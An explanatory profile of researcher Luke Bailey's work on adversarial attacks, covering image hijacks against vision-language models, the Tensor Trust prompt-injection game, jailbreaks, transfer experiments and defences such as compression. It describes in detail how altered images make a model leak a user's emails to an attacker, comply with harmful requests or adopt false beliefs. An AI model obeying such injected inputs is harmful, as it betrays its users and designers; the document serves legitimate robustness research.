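# Luke Bailey's research on image hijacks and adversarial attacks on AI systems

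## Who is Luke Bailey, and what have they studied?

Luke Bailey is a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University who studies how people can choose inputs that make AI models misbehave. Bailey's work includes "image hijacks", slightly altered pictures that take control of a model's answers, and Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to break one another's defences for a language model. Bailey also helped compile the AI Agent Index, a public database of AI systems that act with little human involvement. These are all joint projects, and Bailey's share of the work varies a good deal.

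### Education and early research

Bailey earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics and a master's in computer science at Harvard, according to their Future of Life Institute profile. Their first papers, two from 2022 listed in the dblp bibliography, were not about safety. One was on hardware for a statistical sampling method, and the other was on an automated search for faster, more compact language models.

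As a student, Bailey worked in two research groups, according to a homepage they wrote in their first year at Stanford. At Harvard's Data to Actionable Knowledge lab, their advisers were Weiwei Pan, Yaniv Yacoby and Siddharth Swaroop, and at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, their adviser was Scott Emmons. Bailey was first author of a 2023 workshop paper, "Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature", with Pan and Swaroop among the co-authors. ML Anthology lists the paper under Bailey's name. Soft prompting steers a language model with tuned numbers instead of words. It is closely related to the image attacks because an image's pixels are also numbers that can be tuned.

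Bailey began a doctorate at Stanford in 2024 under Tengyu Ma and Tatsunori Hashimoto. The work is funded by a Stanford Graduate Fellowship and a Vitalik Buterin Fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. According to the institute's profile, Bailey mainly studies robustness, which is a model's ability to keep behaving as intended when given inputs designed to break it. The profile mentions improving robustness through new training algorithms and a better theoretical understanding of how models fail.

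### An assistant that reads web pages and sends email

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) motivate their attacks with an imagined personal assistant, which also helps explain the field's vocabulary. Suppose a user asks this assistant to summarise a web page about a holiday town. The page has text and photographs, and the assistant can also read the user's inbox and send email.

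The assistant is built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. To send an email, the model writes a command as text, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. A system like this, which plans and acts with little human involvement, is called an AI agent.

An adversarial attack is an input built to make a model behave in a way its developer did not intend. An image hijack is an adversarial attack in which an altered image makes a vision-language model (VLM) behave as the attacker chooses, whatever the user asks. For example, a user might ask a VLM to summarise a web page written by a stranger who has hidden an attack in a photograph. Instead of summarising the page, the model writes a command that emails the user's private messages to the attacker.

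An attacker who wants the photograph to look normal limits how much each pixel value can change. This limit is called the perturbation budget. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. Researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the intended behaviour.

Attackers can also use text. In a prompt injection, text from a user or third party overrides the instructions of the system's designer. In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) give the example of a spammer who sends an email containing an instruction to list that email first in every inbox search. A user might instead type a query that makes the model reveal the designer's hidden instructions, then use them to copy the product.

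A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. The attacker is normally the user, whereas in the spam example the user is the victim. But the techniques overlap, and Toyer and colleagues turned some of the injection attacks from their game into jailbreaks of commercial chatbots.

How an attacker alters the photograph depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. Anyone has this access if the developer publishes the parameters. With black-box access, which is usual for commercial chatbots, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

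A working attack may still fail on a web page, because the attacker does not know what the user will ask the assistant while the photograph is in view. The attack therefore needs context transfer, which means that it works with user prompts it was not built on. The attacker may also not know which model runs the assistant, or may lack its parameters. The attack then needs model transfer, which means that it works against a model it was not built on. A hijack with only context transfer threatens every user of the model it was built on, but not users of other models.

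### The Harvard thesis

Bailey brought the image and text attacks together in a bachelor's thesis, *Misuse of AI Through Adversarial Attacks* (2024). Bailey mainly asks whether people can use adversarial attacks to cause harm with current AI models, and firmly concludes that they can. This route to misuse is worth studying because almost any AI system has to give users access to its input, whatever else it restricts, so if harmful attacks exist, most systems are exposed to them.

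Bailey begins the technical part of the thesis with the Interaction Context Framework, a set of formal definitions of AI systems, model behaviours and adversarial attacks. Bailey presents it as the first formalism to unite three kinds of attack that researchers had treated separately: attacks on discriminative models, prompt injection and jailbreaks. A discriminative model sorts its inputs, for example by deciding whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and it fails when it gives the wrong label. A model that writes free text has no single right answer, so whether its output is a failure depends on what somebody wanted from it. That person is the application's designer in the case of prompt injection, and the developer who trained the model to refuse in the case of a jailbreak. Bailey informally defines an adversarial attack as an input that makes a model act in ways its developers did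 not intend, which is broad enough to cover all three kinds.

The two experimental chapters differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. One assumes access to the model itself. It presents the algorithm behind *Image Hijacks*, called Behaviour Matching in the published paper, which produces images that force four types of harmful behaviour. Bailey also extends existing text attacks to the same behaviours. The other chapter assumes access only to inputs and outputs and covers Tensor Trust, a game whose players supplied more than 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences. Every model the team tested on the resulting benchmarks did poorly. Bailey credits Euan Ong, Stuart Russell and Scott Emmons as collaborators on the image work, and names eleven collaborators on the game.

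The research shows that such attacks exist, since one working attack is enough to establish that. But the experiments measured whether a model produced a particular output, and in Tensor Trust that output was the harmless phrase "access granted" or a player's secret code. Whether an output does harm depends on what the surrounding system can do with it. Showing that most systems are vulnerable would also require attacks that work on the systems people actually use. For images built with white-box access, that depends on whether they also work on other models.

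### The case for caring, and three proposals

The authors give their reasons for worrying in a post titled *Image Hijacks* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post appears on Bailey's profile there, but the authors write as "we" throughout, and its opinions belong to the group rather than to Bailey alone.

Bailey and his co-authors believed they were the first to demonstrate an attack on this type of model that could force an arbitrary behaviour, was barely distinguishable from a harmless input, and could be generated automatically from examples of the behaviour. They allowed that a text-only attack might one day do the same.

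They based their argument about consequences on the AI systems they expected in the future, which would read unfiltered material from the internet, hold sensitive personal data, and act for their users by sending emails, making purchases or running code. The text such a system's model writes determines what the system does, so an attacker who controls the text could control the actions as well. A hijacked chatbot gives a bad answer that a person still has to believe or act on, but the holiday-town assistant would carry out the action itself.

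The post then names three projects that the work could serve:

- **Competition between labs.** The authors wanted AI companies to race one another to build the most robust models. Robustness suits a race, in their view, because it is a problem of controlling AI that researchers can measure and that already matters in practice.
- **Third-party auditing and certification.** Auditors could test for image hijacks at two levels, the companies that build the underlying models and the companies that put those models into products. They could also try to train a hijack for some dangerous capability as a way of finding out whether a model has it.
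- **Liability for harm.** The authors point to the Future of Life Institute, which later awarded Bailey's fellowship, and to the investor Jaan Tallinn as advocates of liability for harms that AI causes. They add that image hijacks may need to be part of the picture when someone assesses such harms.

Auditing is the most developed of these. Splitting it into two levels makes sense, because a product company can give a weak model dangerous powers, such as access to an inbox, that the model's developer never tested. The liability point is hardly a proposal, because the authors do not address the hard part, which is how to divide responsibility among the attacker, the model's developer and the company that connected the model to an email account. As for competition, robustness could already be measured, but it was still slow to improve. In the paper itself, Bailey and colleagues observe that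 the best score on a standard test of robust image classification rose only from 65.88% to 70.69% between October 2020 and August 2023.

One reader commented on the post that most people in AI safety accept that adversarial images are a hard and generally unsolved problem. The reader added that those who doubt the value of the research tend to question its threat model, meaning its assumptions about who would attack and how.

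### Bailey's part in the joint work

The two editions of the AI Agent Index are relevant to the auditing idea because they record what developers disclose about testing their agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 systems, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 in greater depth. Both teams found little public information about safety. The table shows Bailey's place in these projects and in a study of whether image jailbreaks transfer between models.

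| Work | Bailey's place among the authors | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| *Image Hijacks*, Bailey and colleagues | Equal first with Euan Ong, of four | Bailey and Ong |
| *Tensor Trust*, Toyer and colleagues | Fifth of twelve | Sam Toyer |
| Study of image-jailbreak transfer (2024) | Third of sixteen | Rylan Schaeffer (first author) |
| First AI Agent Index, Casper and colleagues | Second of fifteen | Stephen Casper and Noam Kolt |
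| Second AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues | Fourth of nine | Leon Staufer (first author), with Casper and Kolt as senior authors |

Author order is only a rough guide to who did what. Bailey is listed fifth on Tensor Trust, but the team's published statement of contributions credits Bailey with work on the game and the write-up, and with the idea for what the benchmarks should test. That idea shaped the project more than fifth place suggests. On the second index, Bailey is listed fourth only because the six equal contributors, including Bailey, appear in random order.

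*Image Hijacks* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. *Tensor Trust* appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, and the transfer study appeared there in 2025. Bailey has also co-written papers on monitors that read a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and on how reliable these monitors are.

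### Other work since 2025

The author page *Luke Bailey* on CSAuthors lists at least 14 papers up to April 2026, though one, a 2005 entry in a computer animation catalogue, is almost certainly by someone else with the same name. The recent papers cover a wider range of topics than the earlier ones.

In a policy paper, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for counting the money and computing power that go into a model. Regulators increasingly use these amounts to judge how closely they should watch a model, and thresholds based on them only work if everyone counts in the same way. Casper, Bailey and Schreier want rules that companies cannot easily game and that do not discourage companies from reducing risk. They take no position on where any threshold should lie.

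In 2026 Bailey's published work turned towards training algorithms. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), co-written with both of Bailey's advisers, addresses a problem in self-play, where one copy of a model generates exercises and another learns by solving them. Earlier methods rewarded the first copy based only on how often the second succeeded. Over long runs, the first copy began to produce convoluted exercises that scored well but were useless for learning. The team added a third copy, which grades each exercise on how clearly it is stated and how closely it relates to a problem the second copy has not yet solved.

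They tested the method on about 3,300 mathematical statements and used a proof checker to mark the answers. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each. The small model had trained on those same problems throughout, so the comparison shows what a small model can achieve with long training, not that it is better at mathematics in general.

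Bailey is fourth of eight authors on the other 2026 training paper, which is closer to his earlier interest in attacks. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) asked how precisely someone can shape a model through its training texts alone. They trained a text generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, and rewarded it for each paraphrase according to how far they calculated that training on the paraphrase would move a second model towards a chosen goal. By training GPT-2, an older language model, on enough of these paraphrases, they embedded a QR code pattern in its parameters. They note that the same technique could give a model desirable or undesirable properties.

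## How can an altered image control a vision-language model?

A VLM first converts a photograph into numbers. Text comes in separate units called tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker who edits a prompt has to swap one token for another and test the result. Pixel values can be changed by tiny amounts, so an attacker with white-box access can improve an image step by step. Bailey and Euan Ong, who led the work on *Image Hijacks*, built their attacks this way.

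### Behaviour Matching

Bailey and colleagues call their method Behaviour Matching. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a target behaviour, for example that the model answers everything with one particular sentence.
2. The attacker pairs that behaviour with many user prompts, so that every prompt has a reply the attacker would like to see.
3. The attacker gives the model an image together with these prompts, and measures how far its output is from the wanted replies.
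4. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects that gap and adjusts the pixels to shrink it, then goes back to step 3.

The model's own parameters never change. Only the image does.

Context transfer comes from the second step. An image tuned on a single question might work for that question alone, but an image tuned on tens of thousands of unrelated questions has to produce its effect whatever the user asks. The team wrote the whole procedure as one objective:

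$$\hat{x} = \underset{x \,\in\, \text{Image}}{\arg\min} \sum_{ctx \,\in\, C} \mathcal{L}\big(M^{force}_{\phi}(x,\, ctx,\, B(ctx)),\; B(ctx)\big)$$

In words, the hijack is the image with the smallest total gap between what the model produces and what the attacker wants, added up over all the prompts. The symbols mean the following:

- $\hat{x}$ is the finished hijack, and $x$ is any candidate from the set of images that the attacker may use.
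- $ctx$, short for context, is the text of one user prompt, and $C$ is the whole collection of prompts.
- $B(ctx)$ is the output the attacker wants for that prompt. It takes the form of scores for every possible token at each position in the reply.
- $M_{\phi}$ is the VLM, and $\phi$ stands for its fixed parameters. The label "force" means that the model predicts each token of the reply with the earlier tokens of the target reply in front of it, not its own earlier guesses. Otherwise one wrong word near the start could send the rest of the reply somewhere else.
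- $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which measures the gap. When the target is a fixed sentence, the loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. A probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 90% gives about 0.1.

The attacker needs a perturbation budget to keep the finished image looking like a photograph, because nothing in this objective does so. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and if an adjustment would take it to 131, the algorithm sets it back to 128. Every pixel may change by the full 8 at once. In symbols, the limit is $\|\hat{x} - x_{init}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\hat{x}$ is the altered image, $x_{init}$ is the original, $\varepsilon$ is the budget, and the bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single value.

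An attacker might also control only part of what the model sees, such as one picture on a web page that an assistant reads as a screenshot. The team modelled this with a square patch whose pixels could take any value. The patch stayed in the same place in one version, while in the other its position was random each time, as it would be if the attacker did not know the screen's layout.

### Making an image act like a written instruction

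Some behaviours are hard to write out as examples. Suppose an attacker wants the model to answer every question as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. They would need thousands of consistent questions and answers, although a one-sentence instruction would tell the model the same thing. Prompt Matching uses the instruction to produce the examples. The attacker runs the model on each prompt with the instruction placed in front of it, records the output, and then searches for an image that produces the same output when the instruction is absent:

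$$M_{\phi}(\hat{x},\, ctx) \approx M_{\phi}(I,\, p + ctx) \quad \text{for every } ctx$$

Here $p$ is the instruction, $I$ is an ordinary image, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text.

The prompts can come from any general collection and don't have to be about Paris. But the model answers most of them the same way with or without the instruction. A model told that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome still names Washington as the capital of the United States, so its answer shows no effect of the instruction that the image could reproduce.

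Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An instruction can shift many of these probabilities slightly without changing which token is most likely. In an invented example, "Rome" might rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand while "Washington" stays far ahead. Bailey and colleagues therefore train the image on the full probabilities. They cite earlier research in which a small model learned more from each example when it was trained on a larger model's probabilities instead of only its final choice.

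A more direct method would be to make the model's internal representation of the image resemble its representation of the instruction. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this in 2023 but could not get the two close enough to affect the model's behaviour, because VLMs represent images and text too differently. Bailey and colleagues found the same in informal tests. Prompt Matching avoids the problem because it compares only the model's outputs.

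### Four attacks on LLaVA

The experiments used LLaVA, an open VLM from 2023 that joined an image encoder called CLIP to the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. It was among the best open VLMs at the time but is far out of date as of late 2026, so the success rates below do not describe current products.

The fixed-string attack made the model answer everything with a sentence inviting the user to download a guide from a malicious website. A reply counted as a success only if it matched that sentence exactly. The leak attack made the model write a command emailing the user's own text to the attacker. A reply with a stray word before the user's text still counted as a success, but one with a misspelt command name did not, because the software around the model could not have carried out the command.

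For the jailbreak, the team paired harmful requests with replies that begin by agreeing to help. They then read the model's answers to 100 requests and judged whether each made a reasonable effort to comply. The fourth attack used Prompt Matching to give the model the false belief about the Eiffel Tower, and the team judged its answers to 20 questions by hand. In every case, the test prompts were different from those used to build the image.

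| Limit on the image | Fixed string | Leak | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| 64/255 | – | – | – | 70% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
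| Text attack, no altered image | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | – |

A dash marks a combination for which the authors give no result.

When the limit on changes to each pixel tightens from 4/255 to 2/255, the success rate falls from 94% to 0% for the fixed-string attack and from 80% to 0% for the leak attack. In the jailbreak test, the unaltered image already had a 4% success rate, probably because training LLaVA to process images had weakened some of Llama 2's safety training. "Image Hijacks" reports that the attack raised this rate under every limit tested, but the gain at 2/255 and below is four to six requests out of 100, which could easily be chance.

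Two of the attacks did worse when the image could be altered more. The leak attack did better at 4/255 than at 8/255, and the jailbreak did better at 4/255 than with no limit. Any image allowed under a tight budget is also allowed under a looser one, so the search must have missed the best images under the looser budgets. For the jailbreak, Bailey and his coauthors found that the image had overfit its training examples, and the model would agree to help and then stop. The zeros at 2/255 likewise show only that this search found no hijack there, and a better search might find one.

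The patches tell a similar story for the two attacks on which the team tried them.

| Patch | Fixed string | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Same place, 100 pixels wide | 100% | 92% |
| Same place, 80 pixels wide | 100% | 79% |
| Same place, 60 pixels wide | 95% | 4% |
| Same place, 40 pixels wide | 0% | 0% |
| Moving, 200 pixels wide | 99% | 36% |
| Moving, 160 pixels wide | 98% | 0% |
| Moving, 120 pixels wide | 0% | 0% |

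A 60-pixel patch, which covers 7% of the image LLaVA sees, was enough to force the fixed sentence when the patch stayed in one place. When its position could change, the patch had to cover about half the image. The leak attack is consistently harder, presumably because the model has to reproduce a template perfectly and copy the user's text into it.

The choice of photograph hardly mattered. Most of the experiments started from one picture of the Eiffel Tower, so the team repeated the leak attack at 32/255 with five random photographs and a different nonsense template for each. The average success rate was 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

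### Do the headline claims hold up?

Bailey and colleagues state in their abstract that all four types of attack succeed more than 80% of the time and need only small changes to the image. Both claims are fair for the first three types, which each succeeded at least 90% of the time when pixel changes were limited to 16/255 of the full range.

The false-belief attack succeeded 85% of the time when the image could be anything, but only 5% of the time, or on one question out of 20, when changes to the image were limited to 8/255. The 85% is a loose estimate because it represents 17 of only 20 questions, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 62% and 97%. The attack does show that an image can convey an idea and not just a phrase. When asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower, the hijacked model named the Tiber, although the instruction had not mentioned that river.

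The authors also claim that image attacks beat the best text attacks of the time. They compared their images with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that searches for a string of gibberish to add to the end of each prompt. On jailbreaks, the text attack scored 82%. Images with budgets of 8/255 to 32/255 scored higher, but the 4/255 image scored 76% and the unlimited image only 64%. Images therefore have a modest advantage on jailbreaks, the attack that matters most to a malicious user, and only at some budgets.

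For the other two attacks the gap is much wider. The text attack scored 13.5% on the fixed string and 0% on the leak. The 13.5% understates how well it worked, since most of the model's replies did contain the target sentence, followed by some wrong tokens. The paper counts these replies as failures because a garbled link might not work or might make the user suspicious. That is reasonable, though a user could still follow an intact link with wrong text after it. In the leak attack, the model wrote fragments of the email command but never filled it in correctly.

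### What was new in 2023

Several other groups were attacking vision-language models with images at the same time. According to the comparison in the image hijacks paper, the groups of Nicholas Carlini, Xiangyu Qi and Erfan Shayegani had made images that led a model to write toxic text, and Qi's and Shayegani's groups had also produced jailbreaks. Bagdasaryan's group had forced models to output chosen strings, as had Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein. Yunqing Zhao and colleagues had made a model mistake one picture for another.

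Earlier work had already used the fixed-string attack, the jailbreak and a perturbation budget. Bailey and colleagues added the leak attack, Prompt Matching, tests with patches, and comparisons with text attacks on more than one behaviour. They also used one method for all the attacks, so a new attack needs a new set of examples rather than a new algorithm. It is less clear how much they added on context transfer. They write that the earlier fixed-string attacks did not clearly demonstrate it, but in their comparison table they credit Bagdasaryan's group with measuring it.

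Bagdasaryan's group also came close to the idea behind Prompt Matching. In the abstract that the security writer Schneier (2023) reprinted that July in *Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, they describe images and sounds that make the rest of a conversation follow the attacker's instruction. Two years later the approaches had more or less merged. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Bagdasaryan, hid instructions in images to change the style, sentiment or point of view of a model's answers about them. They describe these images as soft prompts, the technique that Bailey had studied in text at Harvard.

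### Would compression stop it?

A hijack depends on the exact values of many pixels, so an obvious defence is to disturb those values. Bailey and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on their fixed-string images: adding random noise, and saving the images as JPEG files, which discard fine detail to take up less space.

Images with larger perturbation budgets withstood noise better than images with smaller ones. The moving patches withstood both noise and compression, even at high levels, probably because the search had produced recognisable features in them: words from the target sentence such as "malware" and "download", a downward arrow, and what looks like the Windows logo. Bailey and his colleagues suggest that a patch which may appear anywhere cannot exploit quirks tied to one position, and has to rely on features that the model reads in the same way wherever they are. Noise and compression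 leave such features intact for both models and people. The hijacks that survived best were therefore also the easiest for a person to spot, since the patch covers half the picture and has "malware" written in it.

In these tests, the team used few prompts and measured only whether the attack still worked, not how much the noise or compression damaged the model's ordinary answers. They also had not built the images to survive either defence, but an attacker who knew about the defence would.

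When the authors posted about the work on LessWrong, a discussion site, one commenter proposed compressing every image much more heavily than JPEG does before it reaches the model. Another replied that people had tried such things before. A paper on image classifiers had proposed a set of defences, with cropping, rescaling and JPEG compression among its baselines, and had reported 60% accuracy under attack. A later paper reduced that to 0% with attacks designed around the defence. The second commenter added that if compression were enough, researchers would know by now.

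The supporters of compression were not persuaded. One participant offered to bet perhaps $2,000 that they could build a system from compression and several models that would still be right more than half the time after another year of attacks, excluding images that look obviously mangled to a person. Someone else objected that a model that received so little visual detail would not be competitive. The reply was that chatbots seldom need much detail, and that people with very poor vision hold long conversations about their surroundings without anyone noticing their poor vision.

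One of the paper's authors then conceded that compression might well stop the images made under a perturbation budget, though possibly not the moving patches, but expected attackers to find a way round any defence that worked. The author also pointed out that LLaVA already shrank its input to roughly 200 by 200 pixels, so the attacks had succeeded on low-resolution images.

The fall from 60% to 0% is good evidence that a defence means little until someone who knows exactly how it works has attacked it, and the paper did not test compression of VLM images this way. But the result covers only one set of defences for classifiers, so it does not show that much heavier compression must fail. Researchers have since built compressors designed to keep what people notice and drop the rest, as one of the commenters had suggested. These have protected image classifiers better than JPEG, and they kept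 much of their effect even when the attacker had access to them.

Nicholas Carlini, who has spent years breaking such defences, writes that they have been very hard to design. The participant who brought up the broken defence recommended certified robustness instead, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's prediction. No new attack can get around that guarantee while staying within the budget, but a certificate for changes of up to 8/255 would not apply to a patch whose pixels can take any value. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certification is not yet ready for real systems. Among other problems, practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing between schemes, and the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more security than they get.

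### Image classifiers since 2023

Bailey and colleagues warned that image hijacks might take years to solve, citing slow progress in defending image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best accuracy in August 2023 was 70.69% against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

Progress since then has been just as slow. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveys the 98 models on the same leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The best scores 75.28%, a gain of less than five points. This gain comes with lower accuracy on unaltered photographs, where the same model gets 93.6% right and the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the robust models that Bunzel lists average 46.69% under attack, even though the attacker is allowed to change each image only half as much.

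Part of the remaining gap may come from the altered images rather than the models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a model that reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10, and estimates that scores will level off however much computing power goes into training. People also misclassified many of the altered images that the model got wrong. In those cases, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted, so no classifier should be expected to recover it.

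The classifier test is also only loosely comparable to hijacking. A classifier fails the test if it gives any wrong label, whereas a hijacker has to make the model write a particular sentence or a working email command, which is harder. A VLM could therefore fall well short of perfect on the classifier's test and still be difficult to hijack.

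## Do these images work on unfamiliar models and on agents that use a computer?

An attacker without a commercial model's parameters would have to build the image on an open model and hope that it also worked on the commercial one. Bailey and colleagues tested this transfer with their fixed-string attack on two open VLMs, LLaVA and BLIP-2. Images built on either model never worked on the other.

The team then built one image using two models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, by adding their losses together. With new user prompts, the image succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% of the time on InstructBLIP. On BLIP-2, which the team hadn't used to build it, it succeeded 0% of the time. This was a generous test, because the team reported whichever of several attempts came closest to working on BLIP-2.

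The loss on BLIP-2 did fall as the search went on, from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so the typical probability that BLIP-2 gave to the right next token rose from under 1% to between 2% and 5%. That is still far too low to force a whole sentence, but Bailey and colleagues suggested that optimizing an image on more models might achieve transfer.

### More than 40 models

Bailey and 15 co-authors, led by Rylan Schaeffer, ran a much larger test in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024). They attacked and evaluated more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 that they made. They used jailbreaks instead of fixed sentences, which should have made transfer easier, since many different replies can satisfy a harmful request. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial language model, scored how harmful and useful each reply was.

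They first built each image on a single model. Every image jailbroke that model, but almost none affected the others, even when two models shared an image encoder or a language model. They then built images on several models at once, as the 2023 paper had suggested, using three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it.

Oddly, jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images offer too much freedom. The number of possible images at the size they used has about 1.9 million digits, while the number of possible strings in a typical text attack has about 100 digits. A search could therefore find an image that exploits a separate quirk in each of the eight models, without exploiting any weakness that all VLMs share. If they are right, adding more models will not help much by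 itself.

The images did transfer between closely related models. The team took four VLMs that started from identical parameters and had overlapping training data, and built an image to attack one of them. The image raised the score for harmful and useful replies on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built to attack.

Small differences in training weakened or removed the effect. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data raised the same model's score after three passes only from 30% to about 40%. It had no effect on a version whose training included an extra early stage that adjusted only the part connecting the image encoder to the language model. But an image built on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as one built on the target itself, except when the target was that two-stage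 version.

An outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a company's secret model to practise on. A product built on an open model is easier to attack, because the attacker can download the original and make the copies.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that they mostly failed to find transfer attacks on VLMs despite serious effort. They explicitly do not claim that none exist, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, have since achieved partial transfer to three small commercial models, with an average success rate of 32%, compared with 20% with no attack.

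### Why would text attacks transfer and image attacks fail?

The failure was puzzling because other adversarial attacks do transfer. Images that fool one classifier often fool another, and gibberish strings developed on open language models had jailbroken GPT-4 and Claude 2. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Bailey discussed the idea with them early on but is not an author.

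They distinguish between the input that a model receives and its internal representation, the numbers into which it converts that input. They claim that attacks on the input can transfer because models share it, while attacks on the representation transfer only if the two models happen to represent things similarly.

Their argument starts with two simple networks, here called A and B, that always give the same output. Network A converts an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, multiplies each number by a weight from the list $w$, and adds up the results:

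$$f_A(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Network B uses the same representation after a rotation, and rotates the weights to match. If $Q$ is the matrix that describes the rotation, then

$$f_B(x) = (Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f_A(x)$$

An attacker who changes the input $x$ therefore does exactly the same damage to both networks. Now suppose the attacker instead adds a small list of numbers, $\delta$, to the representation. A's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, and B's changes by $(Q^{T}w)\cdot\delta$, which equals $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. For a given size of $\delta$, the attack that does most damage to A points in the same direction as $w$. The share of the damage that carries over to B is then

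$$\frac{w\cdot(Q\delta)}{w\cdot\delta} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version $Qw$.

A case with two numbers shows how a 90-degree rotation cancels the attack. Let A's weights be $(1, 0)$ and its representation of some input be $(3, 2)$, so that its output is 3. After a quarter turn, B's weights are $(0, -1)$ and its representation is $(2, -3)$, and its output is also 3. The attacker adds $(1, 0)$ to each representation:

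| | Weights | Representation after the attack | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0) | (4, 2) | 3 | 4 |
| Network B | (0, −1) | (3, −3) | 3 | 3 |

The attack raises A's output but doesn't change B's, because it changes a number that has zero weight in B. If the angle were 45 degrees, the attack would raise B's output by about 71% as much as A's. At 180 degrees, it would lower B's output.

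Real representations are much longer lists, and with that many dimensions almost every random rotation turns $w$ by close to 90 degrees. With 4,096 numbers, a common length in language models, the effect on B would average about 1.2% of the effect on A in size, and would be as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image attack on one VLM need not transfer to another that receives the same photograph, because the language model inside a VLM never receives the pixels. An image encoder and a connecting component, the projector, first turn the pixels into internal numbers, and each VLM learns its own way of doing this. An altered photograph therefore reaches the language model as a change to its internal representation, whereas text reaches it as tokens.

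Their experiments support this. When they built text attacks on pairs of VLMs and tried them on 14 others, some worked every time. They also compared how VLMs represent the same pictures just after the projector, and no two models were alike. When they altered those representations directly instead of the pixels, the attacks did transfer, so the projector seems to be the obstacle. An attacker who can only supply an image cannot alter the representations directly.

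They found the same pattern in text-only language models. Soft prompts, the tuned numbers Bailey had studied at Harvard, rarely transferred between independently developed models but transferred well among 13 versions of one model that had received different amounts and kinds of extra training. These versions had nearly identical representations. This fits the earlier study's finding of partial transfer between closely related models.

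The explanation is still incomplete. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that their measures of similarity have no proven link to transfer. They studied only VLMs with a separate projector. Another group found no transfer between models that process images and text together from the start, and Gupta and colleagues can only suggest that those models also represent images differently. A shared input does not guarantee transfer either, since the same text attack could succeed every time on one VLM and never on another. It is hardest to explain why one kind of image attack transfers very well.

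### Changing the picture or giving an order

An attacker can alter an image so that a model misreads what it shows, or so that it carries instructions to the model. Suppose a user asks a model to describe a photo of a cat. In the first case, the model might describe a street market, still following the user's request but getting the content wrong. In the second, it would ignore the request and do what the attacker wanted.

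Bailey and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023 because two other groups had already made content-changing images that transferred to models they could not access. They argued that those methods, which alter the model's internal representation of the image, do not simply extend to instructions.

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They counted an attack as a success when the model's description of the altered image was close enough to its description of a different picture they had chosen. Their images therefore change what the model recognizes in the picture and don't carry instructions.

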